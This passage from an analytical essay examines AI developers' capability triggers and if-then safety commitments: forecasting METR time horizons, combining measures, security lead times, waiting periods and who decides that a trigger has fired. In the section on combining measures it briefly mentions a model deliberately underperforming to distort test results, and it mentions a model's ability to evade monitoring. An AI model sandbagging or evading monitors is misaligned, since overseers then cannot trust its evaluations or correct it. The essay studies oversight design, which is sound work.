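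On an index that rises in a straight line, the company sets its trigger by subtracting points from the danger level instead of halving it. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 AECI points a year, six months of warning requires a trigger about 7 points below the danger level. But scores can jump when new models come out. The post *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier. Such a gain had previously taken about six months. A single jump of that size could take a company from below the trigger to above the danger level with no warning. The company could lower its trigger by the size of the largest recent jump, or test models while they are still in training.

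### Security needs the longest warning

Protecting a model's weights from theft is probably the slowest safeguard to build. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director Painter (2025) explains that many companies use security levels from a report by RAND, a research organisation. The lower levels match ordinary commercial practice. Level 3 should deter hacking groups without state backing. Higher levels are meant to deter states, and experts disagree about whether a company can do that, or for how long.

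Some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. Someone told Painter that meeting the proposed requirements might mean moving a whole team of 30 from research to security. For a company like that, committing to better security in effect means committing to halt research, even if the policy doesn't say so.

Larger companies have trouble too. In February 2026, Anthropic moved RAND's Level 4, which would protect against theft by states, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI also reports Karnofsky's view that Level 5 isn't currently possible. If he is right, even an early trigger wouldn't ensure that Level 5 is ready in time.

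A feasible safeguard can still take too long to build. If Level 4 security took two years, which is only a guess for illustration, the trigger for a 160-hour danger level would have to be set at 1.6 hours at the faster pace. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was already past that point, with a horizon of about two hours on METR's revised test. A company in that position should start work immediately and use the trigger to decide when the security must be finished.

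Faster preparation also makes triggers more accurate. If task horizons grow at the faster pace, cutting the lead time from 12 months to six raises the trigger from 16 hours to 50, so fewer harmless models will set it off. Painter made a similar point at the end of his talk, saying that progress on security makes everything else in these policies easier.

### Can anyone forecast the trend well enough?

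The lead-time rule requires a company to forecast only how fast models will improve while it prepares, not when they will become dangerous, but even this is hard. According to *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra's median forecast on 14 January was that the longest task horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and the same chance that it would be above about 40.

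Her method was sensible. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised that figure because the pace might recently have increased.

The following month, METR estimated a task horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Steady exponential growth from five hours in late November 2025 to the forecast 24 hours at the end of 2026 would have reached 12 hours in early July. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, five months earlier. A company that had relied on the forecast for six months of warning would have lost most of that time.

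The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. The test had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Her earlier forecast is only one example, but she knew the data well and it still looked too low within weeks.

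Cotra also gives a reason why horizons might grow faster near a 160-hour trigger. One person has to do a one-hour task more or less in one piece, but a team can divide a month-long project into smaller parts. If AI agents could divide projects equally well, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Measured horizons would then grow faster than exponentially, and the lead-time rule would give too little warning. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

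### Combining several measures

A commitment can rely on several measures, so that one bad test doesn't decide the outcome. Suppose that each of three measures has a 10% chance of a false alarm when models are safe, and a 20% chance of missing the danger when it is real. If their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on how many measures must fire:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed dangers |
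|---|---|---|
| One measure on its own | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 0.8% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 49% |

Suppose three independent measures each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the danger. If any one of them can set off the trigger, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If all three must fire, the chance of missing the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Requiring two out of three gives fewer false alarms and fewer misses than relying on a single measure.

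AI measures often share their errors, so combining them helps less than if their errors were independent. If three measures always agreed, any rule for combining them would give 10% false alarms and 20% misses, the same as one measure alone. Training on code can raise many benchmark scores at once, and a model that deliberately underperforms could distort every test result at once. The time horizon adds little to an index of benchmarks, since Donahue could predict horizons for earlier models almost perfectly from other scores. A better combination would use measures that go wrong for different reasons, such as a benchmark, a trial with people and a record of how staff use AI.

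Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows that whether a trigger fires can depend on how many measures must show acceleration. Epoch fitted several trends to each of four measures and checked which trend best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, so a rule requiring it in any one measure or in a majority would have fired, but a rule requiring it in all four would not. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, so for a commitment about AI automating its own research, even the majority rule would have given a false alarm.

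Voting among measures makes sense only if they all measure the same danger. Kaplan's proposed set covers several dangers, including a model's ability to evade monitoring, which would be worrying even if research hadn't sped up.

### Who decides that a trigger has fired?

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI compares this to marking one's own homework. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted.

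The November disagreement was about Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up AI research. In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so this was a more serious statement than a blog post. Days later METR published its assessment, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. She works at METR but had not contributed to the assessment or seen the confidential evidence.

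According to Cotra, the July version of the policy sets two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. METR's estimates of a roughly twofold speed-up, mostly due to AI, seem to meet both.

The second condition is open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. The argument uses a model in which

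software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI quadruples the work that researchers can do, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. But those researchers have four times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them four times as much compute. If it does, progress becomes four times as fast. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's point is about compute used for experiments.

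People could accept all of this and still disagree about the trigger. If AI is the reason for buying the extra computing power, one reader could attribute the whole fourfold increase to AI and another only part of it. Better measurement can't resolve this disagreement, so the policy's wording needs to specify how much of the increase counts.

Better measurement could at least show whether the computing power increased. In September, Anthropic proposed that companies report on how they do their research, and it published a first set of its own figures. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations check them. Regular figures on how companies divide their computing power would test Tadepalli's explanation. Figures on AI's share of the research could give an earlier warning than an index of finished models.

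A trigger that fires only once AI has fully automated research may fire too late. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

An outside evaluator, rather than the company, could decide whether a trigger has fired. METR is a plausible candidate because it is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But METR can only publish an opinion and cannot make a company act on it.

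A government could have that power, but the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
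- A government body or licensed testers would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block training or deployment unless safety and security had improved to match.

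The last of these is an if-then commitment in law. Together with the testers' power to block a model, it would take the final decision away from the developer. Amodei would also let states pass stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both points but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

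### A waiting period

Unlike a limit on capability, Amodei's proposed speed limit would let a company build a stronger model, but the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security research. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

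This would slow AI development only slightly. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can carry on with their previous best model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) describes the 14-day offer as inadequate almost beyond words. Six generations of models, each with a 14-day wait, would add only 84 days of waiting.

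The wait may be more useful as time for testing. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so a 14-day wait would barely allow a test and would leave little time to act on the result. A 90-day wait would have covered even the 11 weeks that METR took to publish its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic still has to decide when the rule applies, because the wait covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". In July it judged that Claude Opus 5 had not done so, and that model would therefore have needed no wait.

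Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He says no incident caused it. The company therefore slowed down without a published trigger, which shows that it can, but outsiders have no way to predict when it will do so again.

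### When a result is missing or disputed

To deal with missing results, a waiting period could start when an independent tester has a usable result, rather than when training ends. A developer that delayed the test would then only lengthen its own wait.

The rule needs an exception, because a result may be missing through no fault of the developer. METR didn't publish horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were too far apart to use. In such cases the developer could submit its own result, with an auditor watching the test. If the answer is still unclear, it makes sense to require safeguards that the developer can easily remove later.

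If a result is disputed, the commitment could apply the stricter reading for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while a third party chosen in advance decides. This would have placed little burden on Anthropic in November if the consequences were still those of its February policy, under which crossing the research threshold committed the company to pursue safety goals that it described as non-binding. A halt would need more protection against error, such as agreement between two evaluators, because a company can't recover the months it loses to a false alarm.

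### How a published line changes behaviour

A published threshold can do good long before a model crosses it. Painter has seen companies hire more security and safety staff after adopting these policies, because managers realise that unfinished safeguards could delay a new model. This is one adviser's impression, without a comparison group, but he had worked with many of the companies.

A threshold also gives a company reasons to avoid crossing it. The company could deliberately keep a model's score just below the threshold, but there is no well-documented case of a developer doing this. The indicator that implied a 1.97-fold speed-up at Anthropic hints at it only because the result was so close to the threshold of two. If many developers were holding scores down, their results would cluster just below the published thresholds, but there are far too few numerical thresholds and results to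 check.

There is slightly more evidence of companies withholding information. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, though its reasons are unclear. Painter worries about a subtler version, in which models have the dangerous abilities and companies make "half-spirited efforts" to show that they don't.

Cases of companies rewriting their commitments are much better documented. Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. In February, 19 days after releasing the model, it replaced that threshold. The new policy also dropped the commitment to pause and the requirement to make a detailed case that the risks were acceptable. The timing looks bad, but Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said he had been arguing for it for about a year.

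The baseline also changed, from the pace of progress in 2018–2024 in the February version to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much in the July version. A good argument for this change is that the old baseline could have counted ordinary human progress as a dangerous acceleration, since Ho and colleagues found that models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But if the pace after April 2024 is the new baseline, the change also nearly doubled the pace needed to fire the trigger.

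In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argues that a company hasn't committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replies that he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, like GovAI, prefers that the company openly withdraw promises it won't keep. Open withdrawal helps outsiders judge the company, but it doesn't restore the protection they thought they had.

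Competitors' actions can also weaken a company's commitment. Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Painter thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to exceed their own limits because others were exceeding theirs. If that happens, he wants them to announce that they are no longer managing the risk adequately, so that governments know the voluntary system has failed.

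A commitment can make it harder for a company to change its rules when that is convenient, though it can't prevent the change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the approval process from October 2024, in which the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company. The process doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree. A company could add a rule that a weaker version of a commitment never applies to a model already in training, so that it can't change a threshold after seeing whether its newest model crosses it.
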